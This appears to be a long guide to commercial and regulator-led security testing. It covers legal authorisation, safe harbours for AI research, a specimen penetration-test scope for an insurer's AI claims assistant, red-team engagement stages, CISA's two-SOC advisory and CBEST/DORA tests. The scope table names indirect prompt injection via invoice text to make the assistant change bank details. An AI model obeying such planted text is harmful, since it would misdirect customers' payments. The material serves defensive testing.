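Most of the detail about that night comes from the testers and their lawyer. They regard the settlement as proof that the work was authorised, but the case ended without a ruling on whether a state body could authorise a break-in at a county building. Diaz calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the state courts. Six officers accepted the testers' papers, which showed who had hired them, but the sheriff objected that the client had no right to authorise the entry.

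A client can reduce this risk by asking who owns, runs and guards the building at each site, and getting approval from all of them. The Judicial Branch wanted to keep the test secret from law enforcement so that the results would be realistic. Telling only the sheriff, in confidence, would have made the results somewhat less realistic but might have prevented the arrest. Diaz also says that the Judicial Branch distanced itself from the testers once they were in trouble. A testing firm should therefore want a contract that obliges the client to confirm the permission to police at any hour and to pay the testers' legal costs.

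### The model provider's permission

Permission for the claims assistant is divided too, because the insurer runs the application and a separate provider runs the model. The insurer can let testers attack its own software, data and tools, but it can't let them attack the provider's computers or break the provider's terms of use. Test prompts can look just like the misuse those terms forbid. Sinha and colleagues note that leading providers' usage policies often give good-faith researchers no protection.

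Breaking those terms is unlikely to lead to prison, because under the Department of Justice's policy, violating a restriction in a website's terms isn't enough by itself for a federal charge. But *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with dozens of researchers in the US and UK, who named contract law as a risk far more often than hacking laws. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers also fear losing their accounts, and this has happened at many companies.

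If the provider closed the insurer's only account, the assistant would go offline for every customer. The testers should therefore use a separate account with the same model and settings. The insurer should get the provider's written consent, which should name the account, the dates and the kinds of prompt. The insurer should also ask whether the provider will relax its filters for the test. With weaker filters the testers can learn more about the model, but their results no longer describe the product that customers will use.

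Some providers already have a policy that might apply. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy covers testing done solely to identify a reportable vulnerability, using only the steps needed to prove that it exists. That suits a researcher who finds and reports one flaw, but it may not cover a team that sends the same attack 500 times to measure how often it works, so such a team should ask the provider first.

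### Safe harbours for AI testing

A safe harbour is a commitment not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow stated rules. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major model developer offered a comprehensive safe harbour. In January 2026, the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) published one that its customers can choose to adopt. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action, waive some restrictive terms and support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. It applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. If the insurer adopted it, testers would be protected when working on the claims assistant but not on the provider's model.

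US law offers less protection. The Department of Justice's policy covers security research, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, checking whether the assistant treats customers from poorer areas worse may not count as security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office said that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing the technical locks on copyrighted works (reported in Alger, 2024). That decision doesn't change hacking or contract law.

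disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, examined ten state AI bills, four of which had become law by 24 August 2026. It found no safe harbour in any of them for authorised security research that uses a leading AI model, and none in the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress. The state bills regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers. disclose.io's concern is indirect: a developer with a legal duty to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks has another reason to block anything that looks like hacking. It acknowledges that this is an inference. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation and so leaves permitted tests out.

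Independent researchers are most at risk from these gaps, because nobody has hired them. The insurer can give its testers permission directly and ask the provider for any other permission they need.

### Deciding what counts as failure

AI testers have often skipped the planning stage. Sinha and colleagues cite a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red teaming reported any pre-engagement work. Many academic researchers have no client to negotiate with, so commercial testers may do better. But an AI test needs this stage more than an ordinary security test does, because people can disagree about whether the system has failed.

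The two sides need to agree on what counts as a failure. Everyone will call it a failure if the claims assistant shows one customer another's file. They may disagree if it tells a customer "you should be covered for that" when the policy excludes it, because no one has broken in, but the insurer may still face a complaint and perhaps a bill. The definition should be clear enough for an outsider to apply to a transcript, such as "the assistant states or implies that the insurer will pay, and the claims system shows no approval". The two sides should also agree who decides borderline cases before anyone sees the results, because an engineer with a launch date will be tempted to judge them leniently.

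The definition should account for what an attacker gains. Sinha and colleagues report that jailbreak research has been criticized for ignoring whether someone could find the same material with a web search. For example, a tester might get the claims assistant to explain how to pick a lock, which a burglar could already look up online. The insurer might record this as a minor failure and save its engineers' time for the lookup tool.

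Some tests require testers to provoke and read abuse, descriptions of violence or encouragement to self-harm. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to testers with the risk to content moderators, and recommend limiting exposure and providing recovery services. They give no figures on how many testers suffer harm or which measures help. Still, a few precautions take little money or effort. The client can leave out categories it has no use for, and the testing firm can let people decline a category without giving a reason, limit the hours anyone spends on it and pay for counselling. Both should also take legal advice on material that is illegal to create or possess, because the client's permission doesn't make it lawful.

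### A specimen scope for the claims assistant

This scope is for the 15-day architecture-led penetration test that the insurer plans before launch. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | What the insurer and the testers agree |
|---|---|
| Question | Can a customer or a builder use the assistant to read someone else's claim or redirect a payment? |
| Objectives | Logged in as test customer A, read a claim belonging to test customer B. Using only the text of an invoice, get the assistant to change the bank details on a test claim when an employee asks for a summary. |
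| In scope | A staging copy of the assistant, its system prompt, its document search, its tools and the accounts those tools run under |
| Out of scope | The model provider's own systems, live customer records, the rest of the website, and rude answers, which the insurer's staff will check |
| Techniques | Direct and indirect prompt injection and ordinary web-application tests. No denial of service and no messages to real customers or builders. AI testing tools only with the insurer's approval. |
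| Access | Two customer logins, one employee login, tool definitions, design diagrams and logs |
| Hours and volume | Weekdays, 8 am to 6 pm, with at most 5,000 model queries a day |
| Failure | The assistant reveals any detail of another person's claim, uses a tool in a way the logged-in user couldn't, or says a claim is approved when it isn't. The head of claims decides borderline cases. |
| Data | Invented claims only. If real data appears, the testers stop, note the claim number and ring the insurer within an hour. They delete all evidence 30 days after the final report. |
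| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears, a message leaves the staging system, the provider suspends the account, or someone finds signs of another intruder |
| Contacts | The application's owner and a deputy for the insurer, and the lead tester for the firm, all reachable during testing hours |
| Telling it from an attack | The testers use two fixed internet addresses and log the time and account for every session |
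| Welfare | The scope includes no tests for violent or abusive content. A tester who meets some anyway can hand the work to a colleague. |
| Signatures | The insurer's chief technology officer, the company that hosts the staging copy, and the model provider, whose consent names the test account and the dates |

Testing on the staging copy protects customers, but it could hide the most important flaw. Developers often give a test system its own accounts, with different permissions from the live ones. If the lookup tool can read only 50 invented claims in staging but every claim in production, the testers may find nothing wrong. The insurer should give the testers a list of the permissions that each tool's account will have on launch day, and ask them to report any difference from staging.

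## Running a red-team engagement on a company network

Suppose the home insurer spends a year fixing what its first tests found, and its analysts now catch most of the techniques they used to miss. The insurer then buys a six-week red-team engagement. The testers must get a payment to their own account as far as the final approval screen. They have two weeks to break in from outside, and if they fail, the control group will give them a foothold on a claims handler's laptop. They then have three weeks inside the network, followed by a week for clean-up and the debrief.

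### From reconnaissance to a foothold

Reconnaissance means learning about the target before attacking it. The testers look for staff names, the format of the company's email addresses and the systems it exposes to the internet. A job advert for a database administrator may reveal which database the insurer runs. The analysts see almost none of this because most of it happens on other people's websites. They could see the testers visiting the insurer's own login pages, but those visits are hard to pick out because strangers probe the pages all day. The testers record where and when they found each fact so that the insurer can remove information such as a forgotten staff phone list.

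For initial access, the testers must run a program inside the network or log in as an employee. They might send a deceptive email or find a server that lacks an update. Once their program is running, it contacts their server for instructions, a connection called command and control. Defenders have several chances to detect the intrusion. The email filter may catch the message, or an employee may report it. Monitoring software on the laptop may raise an alert about an unfamiliar program, and the network logs will contain regular connections to an address nobody else at the company uses. The testers record the time of each message and click, and a fingerprint of any file they sent, which analysts can search for later.

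At the insurer, the filter blocks the first batch of emails and a claims handler reports the second. On the third Monday, the control group starts the testers' program on another handler's laptop. The insurer has learned that its email defences stopped two attempts, but a patient criminal could try again.

### From the laptop to the payments system

A claims handler's account can open little besides claims files, so the testers look for an account with more access, a step they call gaining privileges. They search for passwords left in files and for overly broad permissions, and in a shared folder they find the password for the account that runs the nightly backups. Defenders could notice one laptop requesting thousands of entries from the directory, the central list of accounts and permissions, or an employee opening folders for the first time. The testers record which file held the password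 but not the password itself.

The testers then start moving between systems. The backup account can reset the password of the helpdesk lead, who administers the payments server. The lead is on holiday and the control group agrees to the reset, so the testers change the password and log in as the lead. Defenders find this hard to spot because the login is valid. It looks odd only to someone who knows that the backup account never resets passwords or that the lead is away. For each move, the testers record the two computers, the account and the time.

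The testers create a payment on the payments server, take it to the approval screen and stop. The security analysts might see a login from an unusual computer, or a finance clerk might notice a payee that nobody in the department set up. The testers save the payment's reference number and a screenshot.

During clean-up, the testers cancel the payment, remove their programs and reverse every change they made, using the list they kept. The list matters because an attacker could use a program they forget to remove. In *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, reports that its red team got into a critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell (a small program for controlling a web server from outside) that an earlier tester had left behind. But testers should leave the defenders' logs alone, because the analysts will need them to retrace the attack.

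At the debrief, the testers and the analysts compare their timelines. For each of the testers' actions, they check whether a log recorded it, whether an alert fired, whether anyone looked at the alert, and what that person did. Engineers need to fix missing logs, whereas an ignored alert may mean that the analysts receive too many. This work can take months. CISA spent about eight months on one assessment in 2023, including three in which its team worked jointly with the defenders.

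### MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE ATT&CK is a free public catalogue of attacker behaviour, compiled from real attacks. It gives testers and analysts the same names for that behaviour, so they can compare notes more easily. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given moment, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. Phishing (T1566) is a technique for the tactic "initial access", and searching for unprotected passwords (T1552) is a technique for "credential access". The tactics roughly follow the stages of an engagement, but attackers go back and forth between them, for example returning to reconnaissance each time they reach a new part of the network.

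At the insurer, the testers would log the shared folder as T1552 with a date and time. Many detection tools label their alerts with the same numbers, so an analyst can check whether any T1552 alert fired that day. A company can also pick techniques from the catalogue and test its defences against them without hiring a red team. CISA recommends doing this testing continually, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026).

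Companies sometimes colour in a chart of the attack techniques they can detect. These charts can easily mislead because each technique covers a whole class of behaviour. An insurer that catches phishing emails with attachments may colour phishing (T1566) green and still miss those with links. The chart also doesn't show whether anybody acts on the alerts.

### Attack paths as a graph

The insurer's testers followed one route to the payments server, but there may be others. Testers can look for them with attack-path analysis, which represents the network as a graph. The points are accounts, groups and computers, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can take control of the second. An attack path is a chain of arrows from a starting point to the objective.

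Suppose the insurer's graph has three starting points, which are a claims handler, a call-centre worker and an outside contractor. The objective is the payments system, which an attacker can control either as the finance manager or as an administrator of the payments server. These are the permissions that matter:

| Permission | Paths that disappear without it |
|---|---|
| Claims handlers can read the shared folder containing the backup account's password | 2 |
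| Call-centre workers can administer the reporting server, and so take over the backup account that runs on it | 2 |
| The contractor can also administer the reporting server | 2 |
| The backup account can reset the helpdesk lead's password | 6 |
| The helpdesk lead can reset the finance manager's password | 3 |
| The helpdesk lead can administer the payments server | 3 |
| The contractor can administer the payments server | 1 |

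There are seven paths. Each of the three starting points leads to the backup account, then to the helpdesk lead, and from there to the payments system by two routes, which makes six. The seventh is the contractor's direct access to the payments server.

Five paths remain if the insurer stops claims handlers from reading the shared folder, but only one remains if it stops the backup account from resetting the helpdesk lead's password. Analysts call that reset permission a choke point because most of the paths depend on it. Removing it also causes little disruption, since a backup account doesn't need to reset anyone's password. Taking away the helpdesk lead's access to the payments server would cut fewer paths and could stop the lead from doing their job.

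The number of paths doesn't measure risk, though. The remaining path is the shortest, requiring only one step from the contractor, so the insurer should address it too. The graph is also only as accurate as its data. Software can read permissions from the directory, but it may not detect a password that somebody once saved in a text file, which the insurer learned about from the testers.

A large company's graph is too big to draw by hand. SpecterOps' *Secure your AI Enterprise* reports 110 million identities, five billion trust relationships and 650 billion attack paths, or about 5,900 paths per identity. SpecterOps sells BloodHound Enterprise, which maps these paths, and doesn't explain how it arrived at the totals. Still, paths multiply wherever several routes in meet several routes out, as they do at the backup account, so it makes sense to look for choke points instead of closing paths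 one at a time. Google Cloud describes a commercial red team that worked along two routes in parallel and found that they kept converging. The team had full control of the client's internal domain less than two days after the first compromise.

### CISA's tale of two SOCs

On 25 August 2026, CISA published an advisory called *A Tale of Two SOCs*. A SOC is a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. CISA had tested two organisations at the same time with similar methods. Both had asked for the test, and CISA named neither. Organisation A is in the government services sector and Organisation B is a water and wastewater utility. According to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), the red team took full control of both domains and reached sensitive business systems and cloud services at each. (A domain is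 the set of accounts and computers that one directory governs.)

At Organisation A, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords. The team used it to send phishing emails from an internal address, and gained footholds on four workstations. An unchanged default setting and a badly configured certificate system then let the team pose as more powerful users. It found passwords stored as readable text and cloud access keys that never expired, and used them to reach three sensitive business systems. Once in the cloud, it read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed the attack. Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* that it also recorded keystrokes and took screenshots on the analysts' computers.

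Nobody had noticed, although the monitoring tools had raised alerts. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the alerts were of low and medium severity and were obscured by thousands of false alarms, some with higher ratings. Analysts investigated one genuine alert, on a server used to manage other computers, but closed it as a false alarm because they couldn't find out who owned the server. The organisation had several SOCs that couldn't see one another's tools, and the analysts had no written procedure for escalating a problem and little authority to act alone.

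At Organisation B, a utility, three employees clicked a link in a phishing email from CISA's red team. The SOC isolated their computers in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut the team's connection, according to Expert Insights' *CISA Red Team Reached Two Cloud Tenants Despite Very Different SOC Maturity* (2026). CISA then switched to assumed breach, and the utility's "trusted agents", the equivalent of a control group, ran the team's program on a computer with ordinary privileges.

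From there the team found a readable password for an account with rights over one of the domain's central servers, and used it to take over the domain. It also reached a gateway to the utility's industrial control systems, but never entered those systems because the gateway couldn't connect out to the internet and the SOC quarantined it. In the cloud, an automated alert led staff to block one suspicious login, but the team got in by another route that required no second login check. It could then read every employee's email from the public internet.

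CISA attributes the difference in detection mainly to people and procedures. *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, says the utility had an advantage because its defenders knew what normal activity looked like and could act quickly without asking permission, not because it had a bigger budget. Organisation A might well have passed an audit. ComplianceHub.Wiki argues that an auditor would have found monitoring software, logs and records of reviewed alerts.

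In the cloud, neither organisation had a mature process for cancelling tokens, the digital passes that keep a user logged in. A thief who has copied a token may still be able to use it elsewhere after defenders isolate the victim's laptop. Neither organisation restricted the conditions under which software accounts could log in, and CISA's red team says it has never seen an organisation use Microsoft's feature for doing so.

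Starks's headline, in which the water sector "passes", is fair to the first part of the test. But GRC Report's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose a Divide in How Security Teams Respond* shows that the defenders caught only some of the team's activity after the restart. The comparison also isn't a clean experiment, because there were only two organisations and the phishing emails at Organisation A came from an internal address, which gives staff more reason to trust them. However, the internal address can't explain why the analysts ignored the alerts that followed.

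### Assumed breach or a full break-in

Assumed breach saves time, and SpecterOps also defends it because breaches are a matter of "when, not if". It quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, as saying that a determined attacker will get in. If so, a company learns more from seeing what happens after that. In the insurer's engagement, two weeks of failed emails took up a third of the time, which the red team could have spent looking for a second route to the payments system.

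Good outer defences can make intrusions less frequent, even if someone will get in eventually. NCSC's *Adversary simulation* guidance describes red teaming as a test of the ability to prevent attacks as well as to detect and respond to them. An engagement that starts inside the network doesn't test whether the outer defences can keep attackers out.

The CISA assessments support both starting from outside the network and starting from a granted foothold. If the team had started inside Organisation A, it might never have found the web application with default passwords, which a criminal could have used the same day. At Organisation B, the defenders' most impressive action was isolating three computers within minutes of a phishing attack, and a test that began from a granted foothold would have skipped that attack. But if CISA had stopped when the defenders shut it out, the utility would have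 thought its security was good while a password for taking over its domain remained in a readable file.

A company that can pay for several weeks of red teaming should have the team try to break in from outside and also work from a foothold inside the network, with a fixed date for granting that foothold. The break-in phase can be shorter if the company has recently paid for a good external penetration test. A company with a small budget should start the team inside the network, since checking the outer defences with phishing simulations and website tests costs less.

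The foothold has to be realistic. If the control group picks an IT administrator's computer, the testers start with privileges that a real intruder would have to gain. If it switches off the computer's monitoring software so that the testers' program will run, it removes one of the defences the engagement is meant to test. A claims handler's laptop with its usual software running is a better choice.

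### Time to detect and time to contain

Time to detect usually runs from the attacker's first action to the moment when a person recognises an intrusion. Time to contain runs from then until the attacker can no longer do anything. Some companies start or stop the clock at other points, so figures from two companies may not be comparable. Here is an illustrative timeline for the insurer, starting when the control group grants the foothold:

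| Time | What the testers do | What the defenders do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (Monday), 09:00 | Start their program on the claims handler's laptop | Nothing, as no alert fires |
| Day 3, 14:00 | Copy the list of accounts from the directory | Receive an alert at 14:02 and close it as a false alarm at 15:30 |
| Day 5, 19:00 | Reset the helpdesk lead's password and log in as the lead | Nothing, though a log records both actions |
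| Day 9, 10:00 | Bring the payment to the final approval screen | Receive an alert at 10:20 about an unusual login to the payments server |
| Day 9, 10:50 | Look round the payments server | Recognise an intrusion |
| Day 9, 11:30 | Lose the laptop and the payments server, but still have two stolen accounts | Isolate both computers |
| Day 9, 16:50 | Lose their remaining access | Disable the stolen accounts and cancel their open sessions |

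The time to detect is eight days, one hour and 50 minutes, and the time to contain is six hours. A real thief could have sent the money 50 minutes before anyone recognised the intrusion.

The head of monitoring could truthfully tell the board that an analyst recognised the attack within 30 minutes of the alert on day nine and isolated the affected computers 40 minutes later. These short times leave out the first eight days and the five hours during which the stolen accounts still worked. If the analyst had recognised the alert on day three instead of closing it, the time to detect would have been two days, six and a half hours. Even if containment had taken another six hours, the testers would have lost their access more than five days before they reached the payment screen. The insurer should start by finding out why the day-three alert looked like a false alarm.

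Averages can also hide failures. Suppose the insurer runs three tests, and its analysts detect one attack in 10 minutes, another in 20 minutes and the third not at all. If the insurer leaves out the third because it has no detection time, the average is 15 minutes, even though that attack could have gone unnoticed for much longer. According to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*, a US agency failed to notice CISA's red team for five months. It is better to report the number of undetected attacks separately.

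### How engagements go wrong

Testers can cause an outage while doing something that looks harmless. Suppose the insurer locks an account after five wrong passwords, and the testers try two common passwords on every account. Some employees have old phones that keep trying an expired password, so their accounts are already close to the limit. On Monday morning, 200 people can't log in, and customers with urgent claims can't reach anyone. The testers have to stop and tell the control group at once, so that the IT staff don't spend the morning looking for the cause. They could have avoided the problem by trying 20 accounts first and waiting a day.

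In other engagements, the defenders find out too early. For example, an IT manager who helped to set up the foothold might mention it to a friend on the monitoring team, and the analysts then check everything twice for the next fortnight. The insurer would get a flattering result and learn little about how its defenders perform in an ordinary week. One sign of a leak is that analysts start searching for the testers' laptop before any alert has fired. The control group can use the remaining time for a purple-team exercise, or wait a couple of months and start again from a different computer. In either case, the final report should mention the leak, because the board may otherwise take a ten-minute detection time at face value.

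Early detection without a leak is a good result, as it was at the water utility. The company then has to decide whether to end the test or grant the red team a new foothold, which is easier to agree on before the test than after the detection.

The testers may also reach the objective too late. If the insurer's team had reached the approval screen at four o'clock on the last Friday, the insurer would know that the route existed but would have learned almost nothing about how its staff respond to an intruder in the payments system. CISA (2023) reports that in a 2022 assessment of a large organisation, the red team ran out of time before it could reach a second sensitive system. A control group can guard against this by setting dates by which it will help the testers if they are stuck. For example, if they haven't found a more powerful account by the end of the first week, it could give them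 the backup account's password. The testers should record any help they receive, since the record also shows which defence held them up.

A team that reaches the objective early and unnoticed can use the remaining time to become deliberately noisier until somebody reacts. CISA's team did this in the 2023 assessment. The organisation it tested in 2022 didn't react even when the team tried to provoke a response.

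## Tests that financial regulators require

The home insurer chose the objective of its red-team engagement, hired the testers and decided what to do about the results. When financial regulators ask a large bank or insurer for threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), they are involved in all of these decisions. Despite its name, TLPT is a red-team engagement, in which testers attack live systems using scenarios based on intelligence about the company's likely attackers. The UK's scheme, CBEST, began in 2014, and the EU has since made similar tests legally mandatory for selected firms.

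The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a 2024 guide for participating firms, describes three ways a test can start. The Bank, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can ask for one as part of their normal supervision or, after an incident, to support and check the repairs. A firm can also volunteer. Since 2024 these regulators have also run STAR-FS, a companion scheme that offers threat-led testing to a wider range of firms.

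### Who does what

Suppose the regulators write to our insurer. It has 40 working days to contact its supervisors and start the process, which involves four parties:

- The regulator names the business services to test, agrees the scope, comments on the intelligence and follows the repairs.
- The control group runs the project for the insurer, manages the risks and can halt the test at any time.
- The threat intelligence provider works out who might attack the insurer and how, and writes the scenarios.
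- The testing provider turns the scenarios into a plan, carries out the attack and rates the defenders.

The insurer hires and pays both providers, which must hold CBEST accreditation. The control group should be a few senior people at the top of the chain for reporting security incidents, so that if an analyst finds the testers and wants to shut down the payments system, the request reaches somebody who knows about the test. The group usually adds only one expert for each system under test, and it needs the regulator's approval to add or remove anyone. If news of the test leaks, the group must tell the regulator immediately.

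Because the insurer pays the providers, it could pressure them for a good result. The Bank of England therefore expects a provider to report a client that it suspects of leaving weak systems out of the scope, warning the security team about the test, or pressing for a more favorable report. The insurer must also report a provider that manipulates the test, and alert the regulators if it suspects the provider of using underqualified staff.

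### From the letter to the repair plan

| Phase | Indicative length | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 6 weeks | Control group, agreed scope, signed contracts |
| Threat intelligence | 10 weeks | Report on the firm as a target, report on likely attackers, draft test plan |
| Penetration testing | 14 weeks | Test report, ratings of the firm's detection, response and threat intelligence |
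| Closure | 4 weeks | Repair plan, debrief |

These phases add up to 34 weeks, or about eight months, but the regulators find that a CBEST takes nine to 12 months on average. Hiring can take longer than planned, and accredited providers may not be available.

During initiation, the regulator identifies the insurer's important business services, meaning those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the insurer or the financial system. Paying claims might be one. The insurer proposes the key systems behind that service, and the regulator and insurer agree what the testers will try to do to them, such as read confidential data, change a record or make a system unavailable. For claims payments, the testers might try to change the bank details on an approved claim.

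The intelligence provider then studies the insurer as an attacker would, looking for leaked documents, exposed servers and job adverts that reveal too much. It avoids touching the insurer's own systems as far as possible, so that the security team doesn't notice. Real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law, so to partly compensate, the insurer gives the provider an overview of the systems in scope. If the provider discovers a serious vulnerability, it tells the control group at once, and the insurer can fix it. The testers can later act as though the vulnerability were still there, so that they don't lose a way in because it was reported.

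At a three-hour workshop, the regulator discusses the intelligence and the testers present their draft plan. Every step must trace back to a scenario and to a system in scope, a connection the Bank calls the "golden thread". Suppose the intelligence shows that a criminal gang has been phoning insurers' helpdesks. The testers could ring the helpdesk, get a finance manager's password reset, log in and try to change the bank details. They could spend a week on a weak-looking marketing website only if they could show how it led to the payment of claims.

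The testers attack live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and usually report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control group can help them reach the next stage, as the insurer did when it gave its testers a foothold. In a CBEST, the regulator must agree to this help and the testers must record it. Some attacks, such as flooding a service with traffic, may be prohibited. The testers may also stop once they reach a point where they could destroy a system.

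Afterwards, the testers interview the security team and rate how well it detected and responded to the attack. The insurer can't vet this rating before the regulator receives it. The testers also say what they think they could have achieved with more time, because a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after 14 weeks.

A CBEST has no pass mark. The insurer writes a repair plan, the regulator comments on it and they agree a final version. Supervisors then track the work for six to 12 months, or longer, and the insurer confirms when it has finished each repair. With a test of average length, the whole process could take between 15 months and two years.

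### The EU's rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the financial firms that authorities select to undergo threat-led tests on live systems. A technical standard, Commission Delegated Regulation 2025/1190, sets out the details. TIBER-EU, an older framework from the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks, explains how to run such a test. The central banks updated it in 2025 to match DORA.

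| | CBEST | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the test | Firms the regulators ask, and volunteers | Firms the authorities select, based on their importance to the financial system and their technology risk |
| How often | No fixed interval | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the frequency |
| Length of the attack | In proportion to the scope | At least 12 weeks |
| Who may attack | Accredited outside testers | Outside testers or, for some firms, approved internal testers |
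| Purple teaming | Not among the minimum criteria | Compulsory after the attack |

DORA exempts the smallest firms. A selected firm can use its own staff as testers if the authority approves and is satisfied that they have enough resources and no conflict of interest. The firm must still use outside testers for every third test, and its intelligence provider must always be external. Significant banks, broadly those that the ECB supervises directly, can't use internal testers.

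CBEST's 14 weeks include planning, rating the defenders and reviewing the results, whereas the EU's 12-week minimum covers only the active attack. A fixed minimum stops a firm from buying a rushed test, though it may be longer than a narrow scope needs. The Bank of England prefers to base a test's length on its scope, and tells firms to extend a test that hasn't covered all its scenarios.

The EU's purple-team requirement improves on CBEST, in which the security team gives interviews and may learn the rest from a report. Our insurer should add a purple-team exercise voluntarily.

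A firm that operates in both London and Frankfurt may be able to satisfy both sets of regulators with one test. UK regulators allow joint tests if the foreign authority agrees and the test meets CBEST's minimum criteria. The firm would also need to plan from the start for the 12-week attack and purple teaming that the EU requires.

### What 13 tests found

Every year the UK regulators publish anonymised findings from CBEST assessments. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, published in January 2026, draws on 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and financial market infrastructures such as payment systems.

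Many of the weaknesses were basic. Testers found systems that hadn't been updated, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets and shared folders. Some accounts had far more access than they needed. Some firms hadn't properly separated their critical systems from the rest of the network, or their software development systems from those that serve customers. Some helpdesks barely checked who was calling. The NCSC, which contributed to the findings, points out that a criminal group, Scattered Spider, has talked helpdesk staff into resetting passwords and login checks.

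Firms also struggled to detect attacks. Poorly tuned monitoring missed the early stages, and some firms didn't inspect their network traffic well enough to spot an attacker hiding in it. Organisation A in CISA's 2026 advisory had similar trouble.

The regulators also counted 469 "successful tactics" across the 13 tests, or about 36 per test. MITRE ATT&CK lists far fewer than 469 tactics, so the total must count the same ones repeatedly. Testers succeeded at many individual steps, but the total doesn't measure how often they reached a critical system.

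These weaknesses recur. In its 2024 guide, the Bank of England stressed the need for "a strong foundation of cyber hygiene", meaning routine measures such as updates and good passwords. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024*, that year's tests found "continued gaps" in firms' foundational defences. In its 2025 findings, the Bank again described some of the gaps as foundational.

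This doesn't prove that CBEST fails to improve the firms it tests. The regulators choose which firms to test each year, so results from different years may cover different firms. The 2025 findings also don't give the number of firms with each weakness or compare any firm's results with its previous ones. A table showing how many firms had fixed their weaknesses by their next CBEST would be much better evidence, and the regulators could publish it without naming the firms.

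The firms' results for threat intelligence look better, with scores above their targets in every area. But the firms scored themselves before the intelligence provider reviewed the evidence, and knowing which gangs are active doesn't fix weaknesses such as passwords stored in spreadsheets.

### Independent intelligence, live systems and supervised repairs

CBEST's independent intelligence is the feature most open to dispute. It stops firms from choosing scenarios they expect to survive and testers from relying on their favourite techniques. The Bank adds that evidence about real attackers helps to justify spending on repairs. But the NCSC left purchased intelligence out of its own new scheme. The 2025 findings give some support to that choice, because most security managers could have named the most common scenarios without ten weeks of research: an attack through a supplier, the manipulation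 of staff and a malicious insider.

The research is probably worthwhile because of the specific details it uncovers. An insurer may know that criminals phone helpdesks, but not that one of its suppliers has published the helpdesk's password-reset procedure. Spending ten weeks to find such details is reasonable for a firm whose failure could hurt the whole financial system. A smaller firm with known weaknesses in its passwords and monitoring would do better to spend the money on fixing them.

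The case for testing live systems is stronger than the case for testing copies, which may lack the forgotten accounts and overworked analysts that let a real attacker in. Testers could break something customers depend on, so the control group prepares a risk plan and can stop the test. The Bank doesn't ask firms to allow destructive attacks just to make a test realistic.

Supervised repairs may be the feature of CBEST that would most benefit other companies. An unregulated client can fix the easiest problems in a report and ignore the rest, whereas in a CBEST test a supervisor keeps asking about the remaining repairs. The Bank of England recommends planning repairs around how much risk they remove and checking that they work, rather than only recording that engineers have made the change. It also urges firms to fix underlying causes. If testers find a password in an insurer's shared folder,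 the insurer should delete it and find out why staff had nowhere safer to keep it.

The Bank also strongly encourages firms to change testing providers between CBESTs, and regulators will question those that don't. A new provider may find a route that the old one missed. A company without a regulator can copy most of this by hiring a different firm next time, having its internal auditors track the repairs and having the testers send their report directly to a board member.

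### What a regulated test costs

The Bank's guide doesn't include a cost estimate for a CBEST, but the insurer's earlier budget, which used a rate of £1,600 a day, allows a rough one. At that rate, three testers working full time for 14 weeks would cost £336,000, and two intelligence analysts working full time for ten weeks would cost £160,000. The total would be £496,000, or about £250,000 if they all worked half time. The insurer's six-week engagement would have cost £144,000 for the same three testers. Accredited specialists may charge more.

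The fees are only part of the cost. Senior staff have to manage a secret project for most of a year, and the repairs could easily cost more than the test. If the testers find that the insurer's network has no internal barriers, rebuilding it may take years. The insurer would have needed to do that work anyway, but the test may make it start sooner.

### The UK's November 2026 proposals

On 19 November 2026, the three UK regulators opened a consultation, CP17/26, on how firms should manage cyber risk. The same day, the FCA reported that October had the second-highest monthly number of cyber incidents in five years (Seers, 2026, *UK finance sector cyber incidents hit second-highest level in five years*). The guidance is mainly for banks, building societies and insurers, but the regulators also advise payment firms and exchanges to follow it (Shepherd, 2026, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to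 bolster cyber resilience*).

The proposals would add no new rules. The Bank describes them as clarifying how firms should meet existing requirements in areas such as governance, operational resilience and supplier management (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). That description doesn't mention a change to CBEST, so the consultation is unlikely to give UK firms a fixed testing interval like the EU's. Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, welcomes the emphasis on outcomes over prescribed controls. However, this emphasis also gives firms more room to argue that their current testing is good enough.

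### Whether AI systems are in scope

Under CBEST's minimum criteria, the scope covers the people, processes, services and technology that support an important business service. A system is therefore in scope if such a service depends on it, whether or not the system contains AI. DORA similarly covers the technology behind a firm's critical or important functions, including technology that an outside company supplies.

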